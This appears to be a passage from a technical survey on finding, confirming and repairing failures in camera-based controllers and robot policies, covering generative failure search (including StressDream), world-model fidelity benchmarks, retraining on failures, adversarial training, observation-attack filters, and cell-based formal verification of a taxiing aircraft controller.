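Drawing new latent variables for every image suits variation that changes from one image to the next, such as electronic noise or spray on the lens. For conditions that persist across images, such as the height of the sun, a wet runway or a scratched lens, drawing the variables once and holding them fixed is more suitable.

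As with sensor bias, a model that draws new latent variables at every time step gives a lasting condition a far lower probability than one that keeps them fixed. Fixing them also makes the search easier. With two fixed latent variables, a grid of 50 by 50 values covers the whole range in 2,500 runs from each start. A search that allows new values at every time step includes all of those runs and vastly more, so it can find failures that no constant condition would cause.

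Neither choosing new latent variables for each image nor keeping them fixed reproduces the dashes of the runway centreline. Suppose that each dash is 36 m long and each gap 24 m. At 5 m/s and one image a second, the camera passes a dash for about seven images and then a gap for about five. With new latent variables for each image, a search could produce a gap in all 20 images, while fixed ones would produce only dashes or only gaps. To get the pattern right, the tester would have to add the distance along the runway to the state and let the search choose only where the run starts.

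Holding a GAN's latent variables fixed does not guarantee a fixed scene, because its training does not force the same latent values to produce the same lighting at every position. A latent variable with a physical meaning, such as the sun altitude that Akinwande and colleagues use, avoids this problem.

### Why the densest point is not a typical one

A search can safely favor values near zero when each image has two latent variables. Large generative models may have a million latent variables per image, and favoring values near zero then misdirects the search.

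For $D$ independent standard normal variables, the density is highest at the zero vector and falls as $e^{-r^2/2}$ with the distance $r$ from it. But the amount of space at distance $r$ grows as $r^{D-1}$, so the share of samples found there is proportional to

$$r^{D-1}e^{-r^2/2}$$

which peaks at $r=\sqrt{D-1}$. In high dimensions, nearly all samples lie in a thin shell of radius about $\sqrt D$. The shell's thickness hardly depends on $D$, as the standard deviation of the radius approaches 0.71. With 1,024 variables, more than 99% of samples lie between 30 and 34 from the origin. The zero vector has about $10^{222}$ times the density of a typical sample, yet the chance of drawing a sample within 16 of it is below $10^{-140}$.

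The most likely sequence of sensor errors is also atypical, like the steady drift in the nine-step example, but this does little harm because a sensor error of zero is a correct reading. But a diffusion model learns to turn noise from the shell into images, and it is almost never trained on noise from anywhere else. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a video model receives noise with too high a density, people in the scene become blurry or turn into vehicles. A controller's failure on such a video does not reveal a weakness that matters on the road.

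Noise can have the right length and still be atypical. A vector whose entries all equal 1 has a length of exactly $\sqrt D$ and the same density as a typical sample, but no random draw would look like it. Typical noise also has to resemble a random draw in other ways, such as having uncorrelated entries.

### StressDream

Seo and colleagues apply this idea to video world models, which generate a video of what happens next from recent camera images and a planned series of actions. A perception surrogate supplies only images, while known equations determine how the vehicle moves. In a video world model, the noise affects both how the scene looks and what happens in it, such as whether coffee beans spill from a bag.

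The video comes from a diffusion model. Once the past images, the actions and the initial noise $\epsilon$ are fixed, the rest of the process involves no randomness, so choosing $\epsilon$ chooses the video. StressDream starts from random noise and adjusts it by gradient ascent to maximise

$$\log\frac{p(\text{yes}\mid o,\ell)}{p(\text{no}\mid o,\ell)}-\lambda_1\bigl(\|\epsilon\|-\sqrt D\bigr)^2-\frac{\lambda_2}{k}\|\hat\Sigma-I\|_F^2-\lambda_3\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)$$

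The first term comes from a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. The model receives the generated video $o$ and a question $\ell$, such as whether the beans have spilled, and the term grows as "yes" becomes more probable relative to "no".

The other three terms keep the noise typical. The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the noise vector's length near $\sqrt D$. For the $\lambda_2$ term, the program shuffles the entries, splits them into blocks of $k$ and computes the matrix $\hat\Sigma$ of average products between positions in a block. This matrix should be close to the identity $I$ for independent noise, whereas the vector of ones gives a matrix full of ones. The $\lambda_3$ term splits the noise into coarse and fine patterns and penalises differences in their power $\hat p$, which discourages stripes and smooth patches.

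Computing the exact gradient of the score requires backpropagating through 50 denoising steps. StressDream instead computes the gradient with respect to the finished video, multiplies it by a constant, and applies it directly to the noise. This approximation is crude, but it worked better than the exact gradient on the one large model where Seo and colleagues could compute both. There, the exact gradient did not raise the score at all, perhaps because of rounding errors.

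### A car with unreliable steering

To test whether the method finds only failures that can really happen, Seo and colleagues built a small simulation with known dynamics. A car moves at 1 m/s, and at each 0.05 s step, its steering command has a 20% chance of reversing. The car fails if it enters a circle of radius 0.25 m. They trained a world model on 4,000 random drives to generate the next image from the current image and action, using 1,024 noise values for each step.

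They then drew 5,000 combinations of a starting state and an action sequence. For each one, they simulated the true dynamics 10,000 times and counted failure as possible if at least one run entered the circle. StressDream identified most of the sequences that could fail and raised few false alarms on the others. Judging each sequence by one random video from the world model, or by the worst of ten, missed many possible failures. Ten random draws have only about a 10% chance of showing a failure that occurs 1% of the time, so even an accurate world model would miss many failures this way.

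Removing the three typicality terms produced many false alarms. So did classifier guidance, a common alternative that leaves the initial noise alone and pushes the image toward failure during denoising. Seo and colleagues also measured how far the generated images lay from the training images:

| Method | Distance from training images |
|---|---|
| One random video | 167.1 |
| Worst of ten random videos | 167.4 |
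| StressDream | 171.7 |
| StressDream without the spectrum term | 172.2 |
| StressDream without the correlation term | 187.3 |
| Classifier guidance | 194.5 |
| StressDream without the length term | 206.1 |
| StressDream without any of the three | 696.6 |

The length term matters most here, while the spectrum term makes almost no difference to this score.

A failure can be improbable even when every noise vector that produces it is typical. About a fifth of all typical noise vectors should make the steering reverse, so the search can pick one of them at every step without a penalty. Twenty reversals in a row have a probability of about $10^{-14}$, but none of the 20 noise vectors looks unusual. Scoring the noise by its density would not help, because noise that reverses the steering has about the same density as noise that doesn't. StressDream therefore shows that a failure is possible under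 the model, but the tester still has to estimate its probability with another method, such as importance sampling.

### Robot arms and road traffic

The larger experiments use two existing world models. Ctrl-World generates five frames at a time from three cameras around a robot arm and has 57,600 noise values. Vista generates 2.5 seconds of video from a car's front camera and has 921,600 noise values, so its typical noise vector has a length of 960. Vista uses one noise vector for all 25 frames of a clip, whereas the experiment with the small car uses a new one for every image.

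For the robot arm, Seo and colleagues recorded 100 failed attempts at six tasks, such as stacking blocks and placing an open bag of coffee beans in a container. They gave the world model the first images and the actions from each attempt, and people judged whether the video it generated showed a failure. The videos showed a failure in 54% of cases without steering and 94% with StressDream.

A generator that showed a failure every time would score 100% on this test, so the method also needs to be checked on cases where no failure should occur. StressDream did generate failures for some attempts that had succeeded on the robot. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these attempts were risky and had succeeded by luck. That is plausible for an open bag held high above a table, but each attempt ran only once, and repeating the same motions would have shown whether luck was the reason. More reassuringly,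 the method produced no spill from a closed coffee bag or an open bag of sticky sweets.

In driving scenes, steering the world model Vista produced the described events more reliably than choosing the best of an equal number of random videos. In five rare situations, 20 steps of steering also did better than 40 random videos. However, Seo and colleagues first had to fine-tune Vista on recorded collisions. When they steered the original model toward a crash, the other vehicle disappeared. A world model trained without examples of a failure may make a dangerous action look safe, however thoroughly the tester searches.

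StressDream also used its generated failures to train a robot policy. The policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, is a large pretrained model that acts on images and written instructions, and it was fine-tuned on 40 successful demonstrations per task. One version weighted all demonstrations equally. The other cut a demonstration's weight to a tenth if StressDream could turn it into a failure. The success rate was 39% with equal weights and 71% with the reduced weights, and it improved on every task, with 20 runs each. This suggests that the generated failures were not random artefacts, since reducing weights based on random artefacts should have helped little. A control that cut the weight of the same number of randomly chosen demonstrations would have strengthened this argument.

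### Fixed actions and a policy in the loop

StressDream tests a given sequence of actions, and Seo and colleagues state that they do not evaluate a complete policy in closed loop. Because the actions are fixed in advance, images cannot change them. The search therefore cannot find failures in which misleading images cause a camera-based controller to steer badly, as in the taxiing failure that Julian and colleagues found. It can also report failures that a policy would have avoided, for instance by slowing down when the bag begins to tip.

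Putting the policy in the loop means generating a short stretch of video, passing it to the policy, and using the policy's actions to generate the next stretch. The search must then choose a series of noise vectors, each of which may affect all later actions. StressDream already generates long robot videos in stretches, but it optimises each stretch before moving on to the next. In the taxiing test, the adversary turned the aircraft right and then sharply left. A search that optimises one stretch at a time would probably miss such a sequence, because the first turn brings the aircraft no closer to the edge where it eventually fails.

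Slow video generation is another obstacle. Vista takes one to two minutes to generate one video on a high-end graphics processor, and 20 steps of steering take about half an hour. The taxiing generator is so small that a tester can run it thousands of times in that time.

### Do world models reproduce the failures of policies?

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video world models with the policy in the loop. Its largest comparison covers five policies, each run 50 times on each of 20 tasks for two-armed robots in the RoboTwin simulator. The policies ran from matching starts in every world model and in the simulator, and the study compared the resulting failures. A second set of simulator runs from the same starts shows how much the results vary by chance.

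In the table, the success correlation shows whether the policies that succeed more often in the simulator also do so in the world model. The type error is the average difference between the simulator and the world model in how often policies make planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The stage correlation shows whether differences between policies in the stage at which they fail, such as grasping or placing, also appear in the world model.

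| Compared with the simulator | Success correlation | Type error (percentage points) | Stage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, second run | 0.942 | 6.1 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 15.9 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | 18.4 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 17.1 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | 21.1 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 23.6 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | 33.5 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | 22.4 | −0.123 |

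None of the world models preserved the differences in where policies fail. In a task where a robot arranges blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of simulator runs. In DreamDojo, it failed there in only 6% of runs, and most of the other failures shifted to the placing stage. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would have tried to fix the wrong part of the policy.

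Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy much less reliable. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates in the simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points. For example, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced one policy's success from 100% to 0%. Four world models showed an increase in success, one showed no change, and two showed a drop of only 20 points. Across all pairs and models, the world models understated the size of the change in 95.2% of comparisons.

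Part of that figure comes from how they chose the pairs. They looked for places where the simulator's results change sharply, and a model with unrelated errors would usually show a smaller change there. If they had looked for sharp changes in the world models instead, the simulator might have shown the smaller ones. The models' smaller changes are still errors, though, because the second run of the simulator reproduced the sharp changes almost exactly.

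These results should lower confidence in failures found with general video models, including Ctrl-World, which StressDream used for its robot experiments. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned Ctrl-World on successes and failures from their six tasks, so it may have been more accurate on those tasks. The results are weak evidence about the small taxiing and braking surrogates, which generate only the image and compute the motion from known equations.

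### From generated failures to real ones

StressDream's 94% is the share of real failures that the world model can reproduce. A tester who finds a generated failure wants to know how likely it is to happen in reality, and that probability can be very different. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 action sequences can really fail, and that a method detects 94% of these but also generates failures for 5% of the safe ones. It then reports about 59 failures, of which only about 9 are real.

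Among these studies, only the small-car experiment checks individual generated failures against the true dynamics. The evidence from real robots is less direct. In *FailureGen* (2026), Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala take the motion from a recorded failure and use a world model to generate what would happen if the robot moved that way in another scene. Of 75 clips they selected as failures, 69 showed the intended failure and 6 showed a different one. Reviewers discarded about a tenth of all generated clips as unusable.

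Adding the 75 clips to a failure detector's training data raised the number of real failures it caught from 28 to 33 out of 36 and cut false alarms from 5 to 0 in 41 clean runs. The generated failures must therefore resemble real ones closely enough to help train a detector. But Santhosh and colleagues did not repeat any of the transferred motions on the robot, so nobody knows whether those particular drops and slips would have occurred.

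Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a world model only on successful runs of a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables, then used the model's uncertainty to raise an alarm during new runs. On 7 successful and 9 failed runs, the method classified 92.0% correctly, averaged over alarm thresholds, compared with 89.3% for the best competing method. A technician controlled the robot remotely, so the failures were not those of a learned policy. Ward and colleagues did not search for failures or test whether generated ones occur on the robot, so their result is not evidence that failures found in a latent space transfer to the real system. *UMI-WM* (2026), a later world model for two-armed robots, accurately cites their work for failure detection.

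Their monitor might still help a tester screen generated failures, since high uncertainty could indicate a video unlike anything in the training data. The tester would need to interpret it carefully, because uncertainty also rose during aborted attempts to grasp a cable, which were not failures.

### Separating controller failures from generator errors

A search for failures rewards anything that ends in a crash, including mistakes by the generator. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Where World Models Break* that a search can find such mistakes efficiently. They searched for large prediction errors in a world model of a robot pushing a T-shaped block. With 64 evaluations per search among 12,016 possible starting conditions and actions, their method found a severe error in 54.7% of searches, and random choice did so in 10.9%. In a separate test, the errors stayed large with new random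 seeds and under neighbouring conditions. A generated failure that persists under a new seed may therefore still be the generator's error.

For a perception surrogate, the motion follows from known equations, so the generated images are the most likely source of a false failure. To check, the tester can use the original simulator to render images at the states along the failing run, under different lighting and at different points along the runway. If the controller also steers the wrong way on some of these, it has a real weakness, at least in the simulator. If it errs only on the generated images, the generator probably caused the failure.

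A video world model can also be wrong about the consequences of an action. Two reruns from the same start, in a trusted simulator or on hardware, help to separate these errors. In one, the robot repeats the recorded actions. In the other, the policy acts again on the new images:

| Repeating the recorded actions | Running the policy again | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Failure | The policy has a real weakness |
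| Failure | Safe | Generated images led the policy to actions it would not otherwise take |
| Safe | Safe | The generator showed a false or very rare consequence |
| Safe | Failure | The policy has a weakness, but not the one in the video |

Each test has to be rerun several times, because the real system also varies from run to run. If a failure occurs in 20% of runs, the chance that it never appears is 11% in ten reruns and about 0.12% in 30. The tester also has to reproduce the conditions that the latent variables represent, which is possible for a sun altitude of 10° but not for an unnamed GAN variable set to 0.7.

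Comparing generated and real runs can also show what kind of weakness the policy has. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot policy that predicts a video of the outcome along with its actions. In familiar scenes, 19 of 20 reviewed failures matched the predicted video, so the policy had chosen bad actions even though its prediction was right. In altered scenes, 13 of 20 failures came from misreading the scene, which led the policy to reach for the wrong object, for example. The policy itself makes these predictions, but a tester can make the same comparison with a separate world model.

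For the taxiing aircraft, the trusted simulator, X-Plane, itself stands in for a real camera. Julian and colleagues suggest checking its accuracy with a real aircraft on a taxiway. A pilot could follow the path of a generated failure up to a safe distance from the pavement's edge while a computer records what the controller would have done. Staying on the centreline would not produce the images on which the controller is predicted to fail.

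## Does retraining on the failures make the controller safer?

Engineers can add confirmed failures to the training data. This is easy for a perception network because the simulator provides the true position and heading for every image it renders, so each image the network got wrong already has a correct label. The retrained controller may still have failures that the search missed, and retraining may have created new ones.

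### The VerifAI taxiing study

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont and colleagues tested Boeing's TaxiNet with a toolkit called VerifAI. VerifAI generates simulated scenes, runs the system in them and records by how much each run met or missed its requirements. Boeing did not tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data. The published figures come from a second round of tests, on a version of TaxiNet that the Berkeley team trained itself, and the results were qualitatively the same.

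Each X-Plane run lasted 30 seconds. The time of day varied from 6 am to 6 pm, and there were six types of cloud, with rain in a third of the runs. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline, up to 30° off course and anywhere along 2,000 m of runway. It had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m of the centreline and then had to stay there, a much stricter requirement than staying on the runway. In more than 4,000 random runs, it met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

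To find the causes, Fremont and colleagues plotted the margin of each run against one condition at a time. The aircraft did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway. The airport map showed that another runway crosses at about 1,450 m, where the centreline and edge markings disappear from the images.

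A third cause was the aircraft's own shadow. Under a clear sky, the aircraft did badly between 2 and 3 pm, although the images were bright and it did very well at noon, the brightest time. The testers noticed that the shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and that clouds make it faint. They repeated the clear-sky runs at different times of day, with and without shadows in X-Plane, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off. They could not have learned this from the plots alone, because the shadow and the angle of the sun change together.

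They then repeated the failing runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run met the requirement, so the steering controller had not caused the failures, and better perception could in principle remove all the failures they had found.

The retrained versions used as many images as the original and the same training settings:

| Version | Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
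|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random conditions from the test scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | Same ranges, spread more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | Half from around the intersection, 35% from the first 400 m | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from images that nobody had chosen for their connection to a failure. The generic set covered the full range of test conditions, which was enough to make performance consistent throughout the day and under every type of cloud. Only the specialised set concentrated on known weak points. The controller retrained on it rarely let the aircraft leave the runway at the intersection, though the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. On the rest of the runway, this controller did worse than the generic and Halton versions, so its lead in the table depends on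 how often the test starts an aircraft near the intersection. The study reports only one trained network per version, so differences of a few points may be due to chance in training.

### Failure images or simply more images

Fremont and colleagues also tried adding images to the generic version's training set instead of replacing it. Adding 20% more generic images raised the share of successful runs from 82% to 85%. Adding images from a failure-focused distribution learned by VerifAI left it at 82%, and adding images of the intersection lowered it to 73%. One possible reason for the drop is that images without runway markings contain little information about position, so the network may have learned to rely on irrelevant details.

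Training on failures worked better in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018). The researchers tested the detector SqueezeDet on synthetic road scenes with one to three cars, varying the cars' positions, the background, and the brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. After training on 1,500 pictures, the detector had a precision (the share of reported cars that are real) and a recall (the share of real cars that it reports) of about 98% on ordinary test pictures. The researchers then collected pictures on which either figure fell below 75%, added 750 of them to the training set and tested the detector on other such pictures.

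Precision rose by 14 to 16 percentage points and recall by 6 to 15, depending on the method used to search for the pictures. Cropping, flipping and blurring the original pictures, a standard way to enlarge a training set, raised each by less than 5 points. The comparison did not test adding 750 ordinary new pictures, the kind of addition that worked best for TaxiNet.

Knowing what the failures had in common reduced the number of pictures needed for retraining. Many of the misread pictures showed cars of unusual design or cluttered backgrounds. A search restricted to such features found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. Retraining on 250 of the resulting pictures improved the detector about as much as retraining on 750 random failures.

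Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the cycle of searching and retraining. The first retraining raised the detector's precision from 70% to 82% on failures kept out of the training set. A new search then found pictures on which the retrained detector's precision was only 59%. The second retraining raised that figure to 82%, but a third search found pictures on which the detector's precision was 53%.

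Precision on newly found failures is always low, because the search selects images on which precision is low. Search time is more informative. The search took about 6 hours for the original detector, 14 after one retraining and 26 after two. The researchers stopped a fourth search after more than 50 hours. If each search tested images at the same rate and collected the same number of failures, the detector failed about a quarter as often after two retrainings. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall. These tests used single images, so they don't show whether a car with the retrained detector would crash less often.

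In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal repeated the search in closed loop. Their taxiing controller uses the steering law of Katz and colleagues. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the set of starting states from which the aircraft will leave the runway. They then retrained the controller on images from that set and recalculated the set for the new controller.

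The set shrank by 20%. The perception network's error fell by 10% on a runway in Atlanta that was not the source of any added images. But the retrained controller did worse than the original in one part of that runway's state space. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns from new data. Replaying the old failures would not have revealed the loss, because the original controller did not fail at those states.

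### Training against an adversary

Reinforcement learning usually provides no list of correct actions for a policy to learn from. In adversarial training, an adversary disturbs the policy's observations during training so that the policy learns to earn reward despite the disturbances.

A policy retrained against a fixed adversary can overfit to it. Schott and colleagues note that such a policy may resist that adversary's noise but remain vulnerable to other attacks. The adversary also becomes less effective, because the retrained policy visits states that the adversary never saw in training. A common remedy is to alternate between training the adversary against the frozen policy and training the policy against the frozen adversary, so that every round includes a new search for failures. Training can become unstable if the adversary changes too quickly, but a policy that trains too long against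 one version can forget how to handle earlier ones. Some methods therefore keep a pool of old adversaries and draw from it throughout training.

Noise that is too weak adds little to the policy's robustness, but if the noise is too strong, the task may become impossible and the policy learns nothing useful.

### Filters for disturbed observations

A filter corrects the policy's observations and leaves the policy unchanged. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter made of two recurrent networks, a detector and a denoiser. The detector learns to reconstruct normal sequences of observations and raises an alarm if any reading differs too much from its reconstruction. After an alarm, the denoiser replaces the observation with its estimate of the true one. The denoiser trains on recorded observations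 with added adversarial noise, so training it does not require making a robot fall.

Xiong and colleagues compared the filter with ATLA, the alternating method that Zhang and colleagues developed with their learned adversary. The table shows the total reward for policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The last three columns give the lowest average reward under any of four attacks, none of which took the filter into account:

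| Robot | ATLA, no attack | Filter, no attack | No defence, worst attack | ATLA, worst attack | Filter, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,220 | 3,201 | 217 | 1,761 | 2,615 |
| Walker2d | 3,819 | 3,980 | −38 | 1,430 | 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,294 | 7,634 | 274 | 4,617 | 3,765 |
| Ant | 5,313 | 5,538 | −351 | 3,765 | 1,042 |
| Humanoid | 4,108 | 4,429 | 396 | 2,719 | 1,695 |

Adversarial training and the filter both helped greatly. Adversarial training gave better worst-case results than the filter on four of the five robots, but its HalfCheetah policy earned about a fifth less reward than an ordinary one when there was no attack. The filter kept between 91% and 100% of the normal reward across ten policies, including five trained with another algorithm.

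In an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, the adversary chose noise that would mislead the policy even after denoising, without triggering the detector. In the worst case, this lowered the defended reward by a further 28%. However, in 23 of the 40 combinations of policy and attack, the reward was higher than under the attack that ignored the filter. An adversary that knows about the filter can always use the old noise, so a well-optimised adaptive attack should do at least as much damage on average. The adaptive attacks were therefore probably far from optimal, and the filter may be weaker than these results suggest.

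A filter also can't repair a policy that acts badly on correct observations, like the highway policy that sped up while the car ahead was braking.

Chakraborty and colleagues instead trained a monitor to recognise images from states that lead to failure, whatever the size of the perception error. Each alarm reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s. The monitor reduced the set of unsafe starting states from 25.75% to 14.83% of the state space. An aircraft moving at 5 m/s and taking 25 images a second needs 20 seconds and 50 m to stop even if every image triggers an alarm, which may explain some of the remaining failures. On a San Francisco runway not seen in training, the monitor caught 99.9% of the dangerous images but classified only about 71% of all images correctly, so false alarms would often slow the aircraft.

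### Repaired robot policies

*VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) turns failures into successful demonstrations for robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. These demonstrations show a robot how to complete a task it has failed, which a corrected position estimate or a filter does not. Seo and colleagues, by contrast, raised a policy's success rate from 39% to 71% by giving risky demonstrations less weight.

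VLAMotor generates random scenes, selects those least like the policy's training data, as measured by the network's internal activity, and removes near-duplicates. When the policy fails, a vision-language model describes what went wrong and plans a repair from 16 skills, such as locating the object again, changing the gripper's width or retrying the grasp. The simulator executes the plan, and if the plan fails, the model tries again with feedback. VLAMotor then trains the policy further on the original training data and the successful runs.

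Liao and colleagues tested three policies on four tasks, such as picking up an object or putting one object into another. The original policies passed 92 of 1,200 tests. The repaired ones passed 683 of 1,200 new tests, an increase of 49 percentage points.

The original policies scored low partly because VLAMotor had selected their tests to make them fail, while the repaired policies faced a different set. In an earlier comparison, two of the original policies passed 10% of the selected tests and 16% of randomly generated ones. After repair, the same two passed 56% of the new tests. Even if all the new tests were random, these two would still have improved by about 40 percentage points.

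On a real robot arm, one original policy failed all 80 tests and its repaired version passed 46. The complete failure suggests the original was poorly suited to this set-up, so ordinary demonstrations from the same simulator might also have helped a great deal, but the experiments didn't test this. They also didn't measure whether the policies became worse at tasks they could already do, although keeping the original training data should limit forgetting.

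### A fair test before and after retraining

Testing a retrained controller on its old failures exaggerates the improvement. Suppose a controller fails at random in 20% of runs, whatever the starting conditions, and a tester collects 100 failing runs. If the tester repeats those runs with new random noise, the controller will pass about 80 of them without any retraining.

A fair test therefore runs a new search for failures on both controllers, with the same budget for each. If the search uses a trained adversary, the tester has to train a new one against each controller, because the old adversary learned to exploit only the old controller's weaknesses. The budget also has to be large enough to distinguish a real improvement from chance. If random testing finds 20 failures in 10,000 runs before retraining and 10 in another 10,000 afterwards, a difference at least that large would occur by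 chance about 10% of the time even if the failure rate had not changed.

The disturbance model and the starting conditions must also stay the same, since weaker noise or easier starts would make any controller look safer. With a fixed disturbance model, a tester can also compare how likely the failures are. If the cost $J$ of the most likely failure rises from 9 to 12 after retraining, the new failure is $e^3$, or about 20, times less likely than the old one. But a search that misses the optimum overestimates this cost, so the increase could also come from a worse second search. Running each search with several random seeds and comparing the lowest costs reduces this risk.

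Testing the retrained controller with new random seeds keeps the test conditions separate from the training data. Retraining involves chance, so the tester should train several copies, some with the failures and some with the same number of additional ordinary examples. Without this comparison, the tester can't tell whether the failures helped or whether any extra data would have. The tester should also run each copy under ordinary conditions to check for any loss of normal performance. If the engineer then trains on the newly found failures, the resulting controller needs another search for failures.

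## How is a camera-based controller formally verified in closed loop?

A safety proof for a camera-based controller has to cover every sequence of images it could receive, which simulated runs cannot do. Most attempts replace the camera with a generative model. Katz and colleagues developed the basic method on the taxiing aircraft, and most later work is on making its results less pessimistic.

### Dividing the states into cells

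Katz and colleagues joined the generator and the perception network into one network whose four inputs are position, heading and two latent variables. Having only four inputs makes it practical to divide them into cells, whereas even two brightness ranges per pixel would give far too many. Splitting position and heading into 128 ranges each gives 16,384 cells. These cover positions from −11 to 11 m and headings from −30° to 30°, so each cell is 17 cm by 0.47°.

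The method has four steps:

1. For each cell, bound the steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent values between −0.8 and 0.8.
2. Use these bounds and the dynamics to calculate a box that contains every state the aircraft can be in when the next image arrives.
3. Record every cell that overlaps the box as a possible successor.
4. Follow the successors backward from the unsafe cells, or forward from the starting cells.

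For the first step, Katz and colleagues used DeepZ, an algorithm that calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a box of inputs. If the bounds are too loose, the program splits the box and recalculates them, until it has found the smallest and largest steering commands to within 0.0001.

### One cell worked through

For example, in the cell with positions from 4.98 to 5.16 m and headings from 0° to 0.47°, the steering law gives angles from about −3.7° to −4.0° with perfect perception. If the real network makes moderate errors, the bounds might be −5° and −3°.

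Adding up the twenty updates for which the aircraft holds each steering angle, with angles in radians and $\sin\theta\approx\theta$, gives

$$\theta' = \theta + \tan\phi, \qquad p' \approx p + 5\,\theta + 2.375\tan\phi$$

Both results increase with $\theta$ and $\phi$, so the extremes lie at the ends of the ranges. The lowest heading is $0° - 5.01° = -5.01°$ and the highest is $0.47° - 3.00° = -2.53°$. The lowest position is $4.98 - 0.21 = 4.78$ m (calculated from the unrounded cell edge), and the highest is $5.16 + 0.04 - 0.12 = 5.07$ m. This box overlaps three columns and six rows of the grid, so the cell has 18 possible successors.

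### Backward and forward propagation

For the backward analysis, the program first marks every cell more than 10 m from the centreline. It then marks each cell that has at least one marked successor, and repeats this until it finds no more to mark. The cell in the example stays unmarked only if all 18 of its successors stay unmarked. An unmarked cell is safe for an unlimited time, because the aircraft can only move from it to other unmarked cells. A marked cell may or may not be safe.

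On the taxiing system, the marked cells inside the runway lie near its edges and have headings that point away from the centreline. From some of these starts, the aircraft leaves the runway even if the network estimates its state perfectly. For example, an aircraft 1 m from the edge and pointing 25° outward crosses the edge in about 0.6 s.

The forward analysis starts with all the cells in a starting region and repeatedly replaces the set with its successors. Katz and colleagues started with every position on the runway and headings within 10° of straight ahead. After 16 s, the set had shrunk to a small region near the centreline and stopped changing. The aircraft therefore stays in that region at every later step, for any images the generator can produce.

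### Where the over-approximation comes from

The second and third steps both add states that the aircraft cannot reach. The second step does this because it treats the state and the steering as if they were independent. Suppose that an error $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and the controller removes half of it, so the next error is $x + u$ with $u = -x/2$. The true result lies between 0 and 0.5. If the program uses only the separate ranges, 0 to 1 for $x$ and −0.5 to 0 for $u$, it has to include combinations such as $x=1$ with $u=0$, and it obtains a range from −0.5 to 1, three times as wide as the true one. Each further step widens the computed range by half, although the true error halves.

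Small cells reduce this problem. With ten cells of width 0.1, the combined result runs from −0.05 to 0.55, only slightly wider than the true range.

The third step adds more states by rounding the box up to whole cells. In the taxiing example, the 18 cells have about twice the area of the box. The next step has to start from all 18 cells, so the excess accumulates.

Cai and colleagues found an extreme case in the braking problem. A car in the farthest and slowest cell is 59.4 to 60 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 m/s. In one control step of 0.05 s it moves at most 1.5 cm, but that can take it into the next cell. The analysis then has to include every position in that cell, even those 0.6 m closer to the obstacle. The car also slows by at least 0.13 m/s, but rounding up to the whole cell raises the upper limit on its speed in the analysis back to 0.3 m/s. The computed set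 therefore advances one cell per step, equivalent to 12 m/s, and reaches the obstacle after about five seconds, so an analysis that rounds after every step could not prove any cell safe at 20 control steps per second.

A controller that issues steering commands more often can therefore be harder to verify, even if it drives better. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak measured this on the taxiing system in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), using a modified version of the cell method. The method classed 90% of cells as safe with one steering command per second, 76% with ten and 0% with a hundred. At a hundred commands per second, a steering angle of 4° changes the heading by only 0.04° per step, less than a tenth of a cell.

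They also tried to avoid the problem by treating the steering as continuous. In each cell, they fitted a linear formula to the network's output and added a margin for its error, which let them use standard tools for differential equations. This version classed 84% of the cells as safe. The result is a proof only if the network's output stays within the margin, and the tools could neither confirm nor refute that for about 80% of the cells. A few of the other cells contained counterexamples, so the 84% is an estimate.

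### Composing the dynamics and unrolling several steps

Cai and colleagues use a separate fix for each type of error. The first is composition, which treats the network and the equations of motion as one function that maps the current state to the next. In the example above, the program would calculate $x - x/2 = x/2$ directly and obtain the exact range.

The first attempt to verify the taxiing aircraft added its dynamics to the network as an extra layer and passed the result to α,β-CROWN, a leading network verifier. This failed because the verifier's initial, loose bounds on the steering angle extended beyond ±90°, where the tangent in the aircraft's equations is infinite. The second attempt used nnenum, a tool that analyses networks of rectified linear units exactly. For each piece of the input space where the network is linear, nnenum uses a star set to describe the outputs together with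 the inputs that produce them, which keeps the link between state and steering. The aircraft's equations are not linear, so the program replaces them with a linear approximation and a bound on its error.

The second remedy, unrolling, joins several control steps into one larger network and rounds to whole cells only at the end. A two-step analysis also has to calculate the states after one step, or it could miss a failure in between.

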